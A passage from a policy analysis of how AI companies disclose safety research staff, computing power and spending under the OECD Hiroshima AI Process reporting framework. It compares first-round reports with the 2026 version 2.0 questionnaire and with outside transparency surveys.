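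Readers can also compare whether companies said they support outside safety research. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon said they do, but Anthropic did not say so in its own text.

These comparisons can show which subjects are common in the industry and which organisations connect several companies. They could help a researcher decide whom to interview or a smaller company find a group to join. They are much weaker evidence about what a company does not do. Google introduced its list of dangers with "such as", so leaving biological threats off the list does not mean that the company ignores them. A count of memberships based on each company's own answers can also miss some. All five companies helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI, but Anthropic did not name it anywhere in its report, and Amazon did not name it in its answers on risk or research.

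Counting activities would be an even worse way to estimate investment. Each activity counts once, however many people work on it and however much it costs. Joining an industry group may require only a fee and some staff time, while training a large model for a single safety experiment could cost far more. The count also depends on how thorough the report's author was, and on whether the company divides its work into many small programmes or a few large ones. Anthropic described no activities in its Section 6 answers, yet a year later it estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety.

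The most promising comparison is between one company's answers at different times, because a company's business and its definition of safety probably change less from year to year than they differ between companies. The best example from the first round is Microsoft's 33% growth, which is informative even though no other company published a similar figure. The figure is reliable only if Microsoft counted the same kinds of staff both times, which is unclear from its report.

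OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google published second reports on 2 October 2026. The OECD's list omits the company name from the row that appears to be Google's. Amazon had not published a second report by late November. The four second reports use a revised questionnaire, so anyone comparing them with the first round has to check whether a different answer is due to a changed question.

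## Why do the reports say so little about resources, and is that a fault?

The lack of figures has three possible explanations. Companies were not asked for any in the version 1 questions. They may also not want to publish figures, or they may not track safety work as a separate cost and so have none to publish. Two outside projects help distinguish between these explanations, because their organisers asked some of the same companies directly about staff and computing power.

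### What companies disclosed when others asked

Seven experts graded nine leading developers on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also surveyed the companies. It asked each one to list any teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" and give the approximate number of technical staff in each, in full-time equivalents, counting each person only once, under their main team. Its examples of safety research included interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also asked companies to distinguish long-term research from work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

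The question therefore included a unit, a counting rule and a rough definition, all of which Section 6 lacked. But the institute did not ask for each company's total number of research staff, so the answers alone could not be converted into a share of that total.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named the two people who lead its safety research and listed eight sub-teams and projects, but gave no sizes. Anthropic named four areas of work "and more", and Meta named its teams, also without sizes. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

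OpenAI mentioned money elsewhere in the survey, although the institute had not asked for amounts. OpenAI wrote that its non-profit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months of March 2026. The plans include foundational safety research, but OpenAI did not say how much would go to it. It also described a $2 million grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health. As in the first-round reports, these sums were for grants and investments rather than the company's own safety staff.

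The other project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is an academic index that scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular piece of information. The two indicators relevant to safety resources cover how a company divides computing power among the teams that build its main model and how many people work in each team.

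The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models includes sample answers that the organisers invented. In one, 15% of computing power goes to safety, and in another, a safety group has 24 people. Companies that didn't clearly divide their computing power could estimate each team's use over the past year to one significant figure. OpenAI's entry for both indicators was "Not disclosed".

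In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google's entry on how it divides its computing power was "We do not disclose this". Its entry on staff described how executives review models before launch and mentioned "matrixed teams", but did not earn the point for staff. Amazon did not earn that point either. It earned only one of the nine points for computing power, probably for naming its supplier, as most companies did.

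Some companies were more open. Wan and colleagues gave AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer the point for disclosing how they divide staff among teams, and gave IBM, Writer and DeepSeek the point for disclosing how they divide computing power. AI21 Labs had also reported to the OECD in the first round, so at least one participant was willing to break down its staff by team when asked. A company could earn either point without listing safety separately, so these disclosures may not include the size of a safety team.

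The table shows how the five companies discussed earlier responded to each project.

| Company | Wan and colleagues: staff and computing power by team | Future of Life Institute: number of safety research staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Not disclosed" for both | Named teams, no sizes |
| Anthropic | Did not submit a report | Named teams, no sizes |
| Google | Refused on computing power; no point for staff | Apparently blank (Google DeepMind) |
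| Microsoft | Declined to take part | Not among the nine companies |
| Amazon | No point for staff; probably none for dividing computing power | Not among the nine companies |

### Which explanation fits best?

The reports say little about resources partly because the wording of Section 6 does not prompt companies to give staff numbers. AI21 Labs shows that some companies are willing to give a rough count. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not give staff numbers even when the Future of Life Institute asked for them.

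Unwillingness is a better explanation for these three companies. The evidence is indirect, because the institute asked a year after the first OECD reports and is a very different body from the OECD. A company might trust the OECD, which does not score reports, more than one that publishes grades. But grading also gives companies a reason to answer, and it was not enough to persuade these three.

Leaving out staff numbers probably lowered a company's grade only slightly in the institute's index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest overall grades, from C+ to C. The experts advised xAI, which did not return the survey, to build a substantial safety team because they saw no evidence that it had a meaningful one. Naming some teams may therefore have been enough to avoid that criticism.

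Microsoft's first-round report suggests that companies object more to numbers defined by others than to numbers in general. Microsoft volunteered a count of its responsible AI staff, which had grown by a third under its own definition, but declined to take part in the transparency index, whose organisers set the definitions.

Google told Stanford CRFM that it withheld the total computing power behind its model because the number, together with other details, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. That is a plausible reason to keep a total secret but a much weaker reason to withhold a percentage. A company could report that safety research used 5% of its research computing power without revealing how many chips it had. Google did not explain why it withheld how computing power was divided between teams.

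There is less evidence on whether companies track safety work as a separate cost, but there are two hints that they may not. Google has "matrixed teams", whose staff usually answer to more than one manager and may split their time between safety and other work. Anthropic based its 2026 estimate of safety's share of its research computing power on best-effort labels, which suggests that it had no complete record. But the estimate shows that a company can produce a useful figure without one.

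Poor records could explain why a company does not publish a total for safety spending, since it would have to divide salaries, chips and overheads between purposes. They do not explain why OpenAI named eight sub-teams and projects without saying roughly how many people worked in them. Both outside projects accepted estimates. OpenAI and Google did not cite missing records when they withheld figures on how they divide their computing power, and it is not known what their internal accounts show.

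### The Tokyo interviews

The interviews by Ema and colleagues come closest to an explanation from the companies themselves. The researchers interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They also approached the other eight, including Anthropic, but could not interview them, in some cases because they got no reply.

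The interviews lasted about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Staff spoke anonymously and not on behalf of their employers, which probably made them more candid. But the published sample questions cover topics such as intended readers, incentives and whether outsiders can verify the answers, and none is about safety budgets. The findings therefore help explain why the reports are vague, but not why any particular company left out its spending.

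Many interviewees were unsure how much detail to give, partly because they were writing for five audiences, from international bodies to their own colleagues. None of these audiences obviously needed to know the size of the safety research budget. Companies that sell to other businesses often had documents ready for clients but were less used to explaining the same things to the public. Ema and colleagues also noted that disclosure involving clients could be particularly sensitive.

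The timing was also awkward for Japanese companies. Their financial year typically ends in March, and the OECD wanted the first reports by 15 April. Ema and colleagues listed this among the internal obstacles to reporting. The deadline would have made it hard to include spending for the year just ended, though a company could have used the previous year's figures.

On 3 June 2025, the researchers held a meeting at the University of Tokyo under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Most of the interviewees came, along with Japanese officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking.

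Ema and colleagues largely agreed with the objectors. They argued that simplistic scores could make companies less willing to take part, and that reporting deserves credit as a voluntary effort to be open. They also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. They thought evaluators should consider differences between industries and cultures, and that external audits might belong in a separate scheme.

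Goodhart's law is a serious concern for measures of safety resources, because safety is so loosely defined. If a ranking rewarded companies for large safety teams, one of the easiest ways to rise would be to count content moderators as safety researchers. A strict definition would limit this, but companies would still have some choice in how to classify people whose work serves several purposes.

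However, the objection is to ranking, and a company can publish a figure without anyone ranking it. Readers could still compare it with the same company's figure a year later. But the OECD cannot promise that others won't use the figures to rank companies. The Future of Life Institute already includes reporting under the Hiroshima process among the 37 indicators its experts consider, so taking part in the scheme contributes to the kind of grade that worried people in Tokyo.

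### The case for open questions

There are four arguments for open questions: the scheme exists so that organisations can learn from each other, it has to suit organisations of every size, it should not expose confidential information, and harder questions could drive participants away. Industry bodies have made only some of these arguments in public. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed the framework as a common format for sharing what companies do, "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". The business group expected the common format to make companies' measures easier to compare. It did not explain how readers would compare answers if each company decided what to disclose, and it did not warn that companies would leave if the questions became more demanding.

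Goldman (2026), Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, wrote in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that countries were adopting different definitions of risk and transparency, and called for a common framework and language. This is a good argument for having one international questionnaire instead of many national ones, but it does not particularly support leaving the questions open. A shared definition of safety research would arguably be part of the common language that Salesforce wants.

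Companies can learn from each other's reports, which is a reasonable defence of the answers on methods. NEC would learn more from a description of how OpenAI tests for bias than from the cost of the tests. Staff numbers could still help a company decide how large a safety team to build. G7 ministers also wanted the monitoring to foster accountability, and for that readers need to know what share of a company's resources goes to safety research.

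The framework covers organisations of every size, and a question about computing power would make little sense to a consultancy or a school. Staff numbers are easier to report, because a small organisation can count its people quickly. Fayston Preparatory School in effect gave its number when it described its project as the work of one author. Bogen and colleagues suggested specifying which questions apply to which kinds of organisation, and possibly creating a lighter version of the framework for those with limited capacity. Either change would let the OECD ask large developers for figures without putting the same burden on everyone else.

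The open format also creates extra work for small organisations. People told Bogen and colleagues that it could put companies off, because they had to spend time working out what to include and how to present it. Asking for one number, with a definition, would at least remove that uncertainty.

Version 1 told organisations to leave out confidential material, so a company that considered its safety budget confidential was following instructions by omitting it. This justification is strongest for exact spending and total computing power. Companies could report staff numbers in broad bands, such as 50 to 100 people, which would reveal little to competitors. Many safety researchers also put their names on published papers, so competitors can already roughly estimate how many a company employs.

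Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers some evidence that stricter reporting requirements could reduce participation. It reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, when the organisers made several indicators stricter. The list of companies also grew from 19 to 23, which explains part of the fall, but only seven of the 14 companies that had submitted reports in 2024 did so again.

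Nobody has shown that the stricter indicators caused the fall. Companies gave Wan and colleagues different reasons for declining. One did not see itself as an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third was too busy. Only the last reason clearly concerns effort, and the organisers wanted information on 100 separate points, usually within four weeks. Adding one question about staff to the OECD form would require much less work.

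The OECD could reduce the risk further by accepting a refusal as an answer. A company that did not want to publish its staff numbers could write "we do not disclose this", as Google did about computing power, and keep its place on the list. Readers would at least know that the company had declined to answer. With the version 1 questions, they cannot tell whether a company withheld a figure, did not have one or never thought of including it.

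### Does vagueness cost companies anything?

Bogen and colleagues made the main counterargument, that companies with strong practices gain little reputational benefit if outsiders cannot distinguish them from companies with weak ones. This applies to safety resources in particular, because a developer that assigns a fifth of its researchers to safety could give the same answers in Section 6 as one that assigns a fiftieth.

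The form allowed any answer, so the company that devotes the largest share of its resources to safety could have published that share, but none of the companies examined here gave such a figure in Section 6. Publishing one may bring a company little credit without a common definition of safety, because a company that defines it narrowly can look worse than a competitor that includes content moderation. Even the largest share might look low beside the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed.

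Better comparisons might not be enough to change this. The transparency index scores every company out of 100, so outsiders can easily tell strong disclosure from weak. Yet the five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all came in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a very high one. IBM scored 95, and the next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, which may be more likely than consumers to reward a supplier for openness.

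If that is right, a reputation for openness will not by itself persuade the largest developers to publish their safety resources, and the OECD would have to ask. Bogen and colleagues proposed examples of follow-up questions for the section on risk, including one about whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, but none about how large safety teams are. The Future of Life Institute asked for staff numbers in a single survey question that included a definition of the work and a rule against double counting.

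## Did the revised questionnaire of 2026 bring out more about resources?

Version 2.0 has no question about how much money, staff time or computing power an organisation puts into safety research, or what share of its total that represents. Any company that gave such a figure in the second round volunteered it, as in the first. The OECD made many other changes, such as turning many open questions into tick-boxes with short follow-ups and marking which kinds of organisation each question suits. The answers are now easier to count, but an organisation can also say less in Section 6 than before.

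### What changed in the form

Organisations from seven countries tested the new version before its launch in Paris on 28 May 2026, according to the OECD (2026). In a press release that day, the OECD said the revisions extended the framework "beyond large model developers", with a particular focus on small and medium-sized companies. Neither document lists fuller disclosure of resources among the aims. Detailed questions about budgets would probably have made it harder to attract small firms.

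The blank form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, begins by asking for the organisation's role. The options are model developer (trains AI models), application developer (builds products on them), deployer (puts those products to use) and "other", and an organisation can tick more than one. It can also give its size, in four bands from "fewer than 10 employees" to "250 or more". Icons beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for.

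The form has 31 numbered questions, down from 39 in version 1, but it also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups. It is therefore simpler mainly because ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph. Asterisks mark the required questions.

Most questions also have a field headed "Tools used / Metrics used", where organisations name entries from an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI or suggest new ones. The field does not collect measurements, so a company could name the test it uses for bias without giving its score.

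### Section 6, old and new

Research and investment is still one of the framework's seven themes, but the section now has two numbered questions instead of four.

| Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 6a: How the organisation advances research and investment in safety, security, fairness and other subjects | 28: Whether it does so, with tick-boxes for eight areas; 28.A: optional description |
| 6b: How it collaborates on and invests in research on content authentication | 27.C, in Section 5: yes, no or not applicable; 27.D: optional description |
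| 6c: Whether it takes part in projects and investments in safety research | No separate question; partnerships are an example in 28.A |
| 6d: What research or investment it pursues to minimise socio-economic or environmental risks | 29: Whether it pursues research or investment related to socio-economic or environmental "considerations"; 29A: optional examples |

The eight areas in question 28 are security, safety, data quality and representativeness, information integrity, system performance and outcomes, explainability or interpretability, transparency, and robustness or reliability. The question also has boxes for "other" and "not applicable".

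Separate boxes for safety and security are an improvement because readers can see whether an organisation reports work on one, the other or both. But the form does not define either term, and 28.A puts all the areas back into a single text box.

The list is also broader than the one in the OECD's version 1 form. Bias and fairness no longer appear by name, and "system performance and outcomes" is new, with accuracy and consistency as examples. Almost every company that sells an AI product tries to make it more accurate, so it can now tick a box in the section on safety research for work it would do anyway.

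Question 28.A comes closest to asking about resources. It asks for a description of "key research or investment initiatives" and suggests what to mention, including dedicated safety teams, funding for research programmes and contributions to open-source safety tools. These prompts are more concrete than anything in the old section, but they ask whether a team exists, not how many people are in it. Adding "and their approximate size" after "dedicated safety teams" would have made this a request for staff numbers.

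Answering 28.A is also optional, because it lacks the asterisk that Question 28 has. The same is true of 29A and Question 29, so an organisation could complete Section 6 with two ticks. Section 4 is stricter. Under 24.A, an organisation that shares research on managing risk must describe how it shares it, but it need not describe the research itself.

The OECD's general rules require organisations to answer all questions, so the Secretariat could in principle treat a blank 28.A as incomplete. That would be hard to justify because the form does not mark the question as required.

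Question 6d was about reducing risks, but its replacement, question 29, is about "considerations". The examples in question 29 include AI adoption, productivity and access to AI tools, which are mostly benefits. Microsoft's digital initiative in Kenya was a poor fit for 6d but would suit question 29 well. The new wording removes an overlap that led NEC and NTT to give much the same answer twice, once about risks and once about benefits. However, no question is now specifically about research on reducing AI's socio-economic or environmental harms, although Action 8 of the Code is about mitigating risk.

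The question about research on content authentication has moved to Section 5, as 27.C. Organisations see it only if they answer "yes" to question 27, on whether they use watermarks, labels or similar techniques. A company like KDDI, which in 2025 was studying watermarks but not yet using them, would answer "no" and so would not see 27.C. It could still tick "information integrity" under question 28 and describe the work there.

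Some economic research may now also appear outside Section 6. Question 20 asks whether an organisation publishes statistics from anonymised usage data to improve understanding of AI's economic effects. Anthropic's Economic Index, which the company cited indirectly under 6d in 2025, would fit there.

### The form does ask about one cost

At the end of Section 3, on transparency, organisations can give an optional estimate of "the total staff time and annual expenses associated with conducting compliance activities". Version 2.0 of the form contains no other request for a sum of money or an amount of staff time.

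Compliance is different from safety research. A company might employ 30 lawyers and auditors to meet its legal duties on AI but nobody to study how models fail. The form does not define "compliance activities", so one organisation could count only the hours it spent on the OECD report, while another could include all its work on AI regulation. Any figure given there should not count towards a company's safety research budget.

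The request still indicates what the OECD considers acceptable. It covers staff and money and specifies a period, while Section 6 does none of these. If organisations can estimate the annual cost of compliance, large developers could presumably do the same for their safety research.

### Which Brookings recommendations did the OECD adopt?

The OECD's new form follows several of Bogen and colleagues' recommendations on structure, but few of those that would make the answers easier to measure or check.

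| Recommendation | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Mix structured and open questions | Adopted |
| Specify which questions apply to which roles | Adopted, with icons beside each question |
| Give different guidance to smaller and larger organisations | Partly: an optional question about size, but no separate guidance |
| Add quantitative measurements | Not for safety resources; only the optional estimate of compliance costs |
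| Set minimum expectations for answers | Partly: asterisks mark required questions, but not the descriptions in Section 6 |
| Provide worked examples of good answers | Partly: lists of things to mention, but no sample answers |
| Encourage answers in the form itself, with short explanations of any links | No such instruction |
| Ask whether independent auditors have reviewed parts of the report | No such question |
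| Let readers filter reports by type and size of organisation | Not on the OECD's list in late November |

Some of these changes might have happened without the Brookings study. In 2025, first-round participants had already suggested structured response options and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation, and the OECD attributes the new version to stakeholder feedback and the pilot results.

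The OECD also covered some of the follow-up questions that Bogen and colleagues proposed for the section on risk. Question 21 has a tick-box for board oversight, and in 2.A the OECD asks who has the authority to release a model and what evidence they need. The OECD still doesn't ask whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure.

Another recommendation was to clarify how the framework relates to other rules, partly to avoid duplicated work. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, as Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe in *Bridging frameworks* (2026), a guest article for the OECD. CeSIA found that the EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the total, are at least partly aligned with the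 rules. A company that has already prepared evidence for EU regulators can reuse some of it, which reduces the work of reporting.

The missing quantitative measures matter most for Section 6. Bogen and colleagues warned that asking for too much detail could discourage participation, especially by smaller companies. Version 2.0 largely removes that problem because the OECD can now direct questions at particular roles. For example, the OECD recommends question 28 for model and application developers but not for deployers. It could also have added a question about the number of safety researchers for model developers alone.

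### Who took part in the second round?

The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026, all submitted between June and September. The OECD's list shows that the group had changed considerably since 2025:

| Country | First round | Second round, as of 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 5 |

France went from no participants to nine, probably in part because it held the G7 presidency in 2026. The nine include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. The newcomer most relevant to safety research is Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own large language models.

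Four more reports followed in November, from Odysai in France, Cognisant in Japan, SUHUL in the United States and By My Side Labs in South Korea. None of the four had reported in the first round.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again in 2026. Google almost certainly did too, since the unnamed American entry matches another unnamed entry from 18 April 2025, the date of Google's first report. Counting Google, 16 of the 31 organisations that reported in 2026 had also reported in 2025.

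Nine first-round participants had not returned by the end of November: ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. The absences of Amazon and AI21 Labs matter particularly for safety resources, because Amazon gave the most detailed figures on outside research in 2025 and AI21 Labs had been willing to disclose how it divided its staff among teams when Wan and colleagues asked.

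Amazon and Mistral AI were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to report under version 2.0, but neither has done so. About 20 of the organisations named on the OECD's pledge list had published a new report by 30 November. Anthropic reported in 2026 although it was not on the list.

Reports are supposed to stay on the OECD's list for no more than one year. Amazon's first report passed that limit on 31 October 2026 but was still listed a month later. The reports from AI21 Labs, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, which date from March and April 2025, were still listed then too. The OECD does not seem to be enforcing the rule strictly, so a company risks little by reporting late.

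### How the new form affects the returning developers

The following comparison uses only the wording of the two forms, not the companies' second-round answers or the OECD's findings about Section 6. It therefore doesn't establish whether any of the four companies volunteered new figures, but it shows which differences between a company's two reports could come from changes in the form alone.

Anthropic's 2025 answers in Section 6 only linked to its website. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must tick at least one box in each of the two questions, and those ticks stay on the OECD's record even if the company edits its website. On the specificity scale, a tick scores 1 because it amounts to a general statement such as "we do research on safety". Anthropic's grade would therefore rise from 0 to 1 even if it left 28.A blank or filled it with another link. The higher grade would not reflect any new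 information about resources.

OpenAI answered two of the four old questions by referring to its answer about labelling AI-generated content. The revised questionnaire drops one of those two questions and places the other directly after the questions on labelling. Fewer cross-references in OpenAI's second report would therefore be weak evidence that the company had become more open. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI replaced the word "heavily" with a number when describing its investment in safety research.

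The prompt about funding research programmes in 28.A is an obvious place for Google to mention the AI Safety Fund. In 2025, Google gave the fund's initial size, $10 million, in its answer to 1f, an open question about outside expertise. Version 2.0 has no direct equivalent of 1f, because it covers outside testing mainly with tick-boxes. If Google's second report omits the figure, the removal of that question could be the reason.

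Microsoft gave its count of responsible AI staff in an answer about training. Question 22.A still covers training, but the prompt for "dedicated safety teams" in 28.A is a more natural place for the number. A 2026 count on the same basis, combined with the growth Microsoft reported in 2025, would show a trend over two years, which none of the other three could offer.

The word "key" in 28.A makes it harder to draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. If a company described eight research programmes in 2025 and three in 2026, it might have closed five or listed only the three it considered most important.

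The new disclaimer also gives companies a reason to be cautious. As in version 1, they are told to leave out confidential material, but they are now also solely responsible for anything they disclose by mistake. The OECD does not screen or redact reports before publishing them. A company lawyer unsure whether a safety budget counted as sensitive would probably advise leaving it out, particularly from an optional answer.

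### What can a tick-box show?

On 23 November 2026, the OECD published its first analysis of the second round, *Inside AI risk management*, by Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo. It is the first of a series and covers the 31 reports published in October. *Inside AI risk management* says that version 2.0 makes practices easier to compare, because readers can see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out.

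The second post in the series, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), covers AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy them. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life, and eight described assessing the whole system around the model, including its tools and data.

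These counts are a clear advance on the OECD's 2025 analysis, whose summary relied on phrases such as "most organisations". They also show why the free text matters. The form has a tick-box for practices that identify the risks of agents, which probably accounts for much of the figure of 20. The figures of 16 and eight are based on what organisations described. If the OECD had published only the figure of 20, readers might have thought that detailed risk assessment was more common than the reports suggest.

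The OECD could use the same method for Section 6 to report, for example, how many organisations do research on interpretability, or whether application developers are less likely than model developers to work on it. If few organisations ticked a subject, governments might fund more research on it themselves.

The number of ticks doesn't measure how much anyone invests, because Question 28 sets no minimum. One employee who spends a few days a year on interpretability could justify the same tick as a team of 50.

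The areas are so broad that many large companies could tick almost all of them. OpenAI could have ticked "robustness or reliability" in 2025 for attacking its own models to find their weaknesses, and SoftBank could have ticked it for building data centres in dispersed locations. If nearly every company ticks a box, readers learn little from it about how the companies differ.

Changes over time will also need careful interpretation, because the group of participants keeps changing. Suppose 20 of 31 organisations, or 65%, tick interpretability in one year. The next year, all 31 repeat their answers, but 29 newcomers join, of which ten tick the box. The share falls to 30 of 60, or 50%, although no organisation has stopped its research. The OECD could avoid this problem by also publishing separate results for organisations that reported in both years.

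The OECD is preparing a longer analytical report on the second round. It first asked for submissions by 1 September 2026 but now plans to include those it receives by 15 January 2027, which gives Amazon and Mistral AI time to take part. For Section 6, the most useful numbers in that report would be how many organisations filled in the optional text in 28.A and how many of those gave an amount of money or a number of staff.
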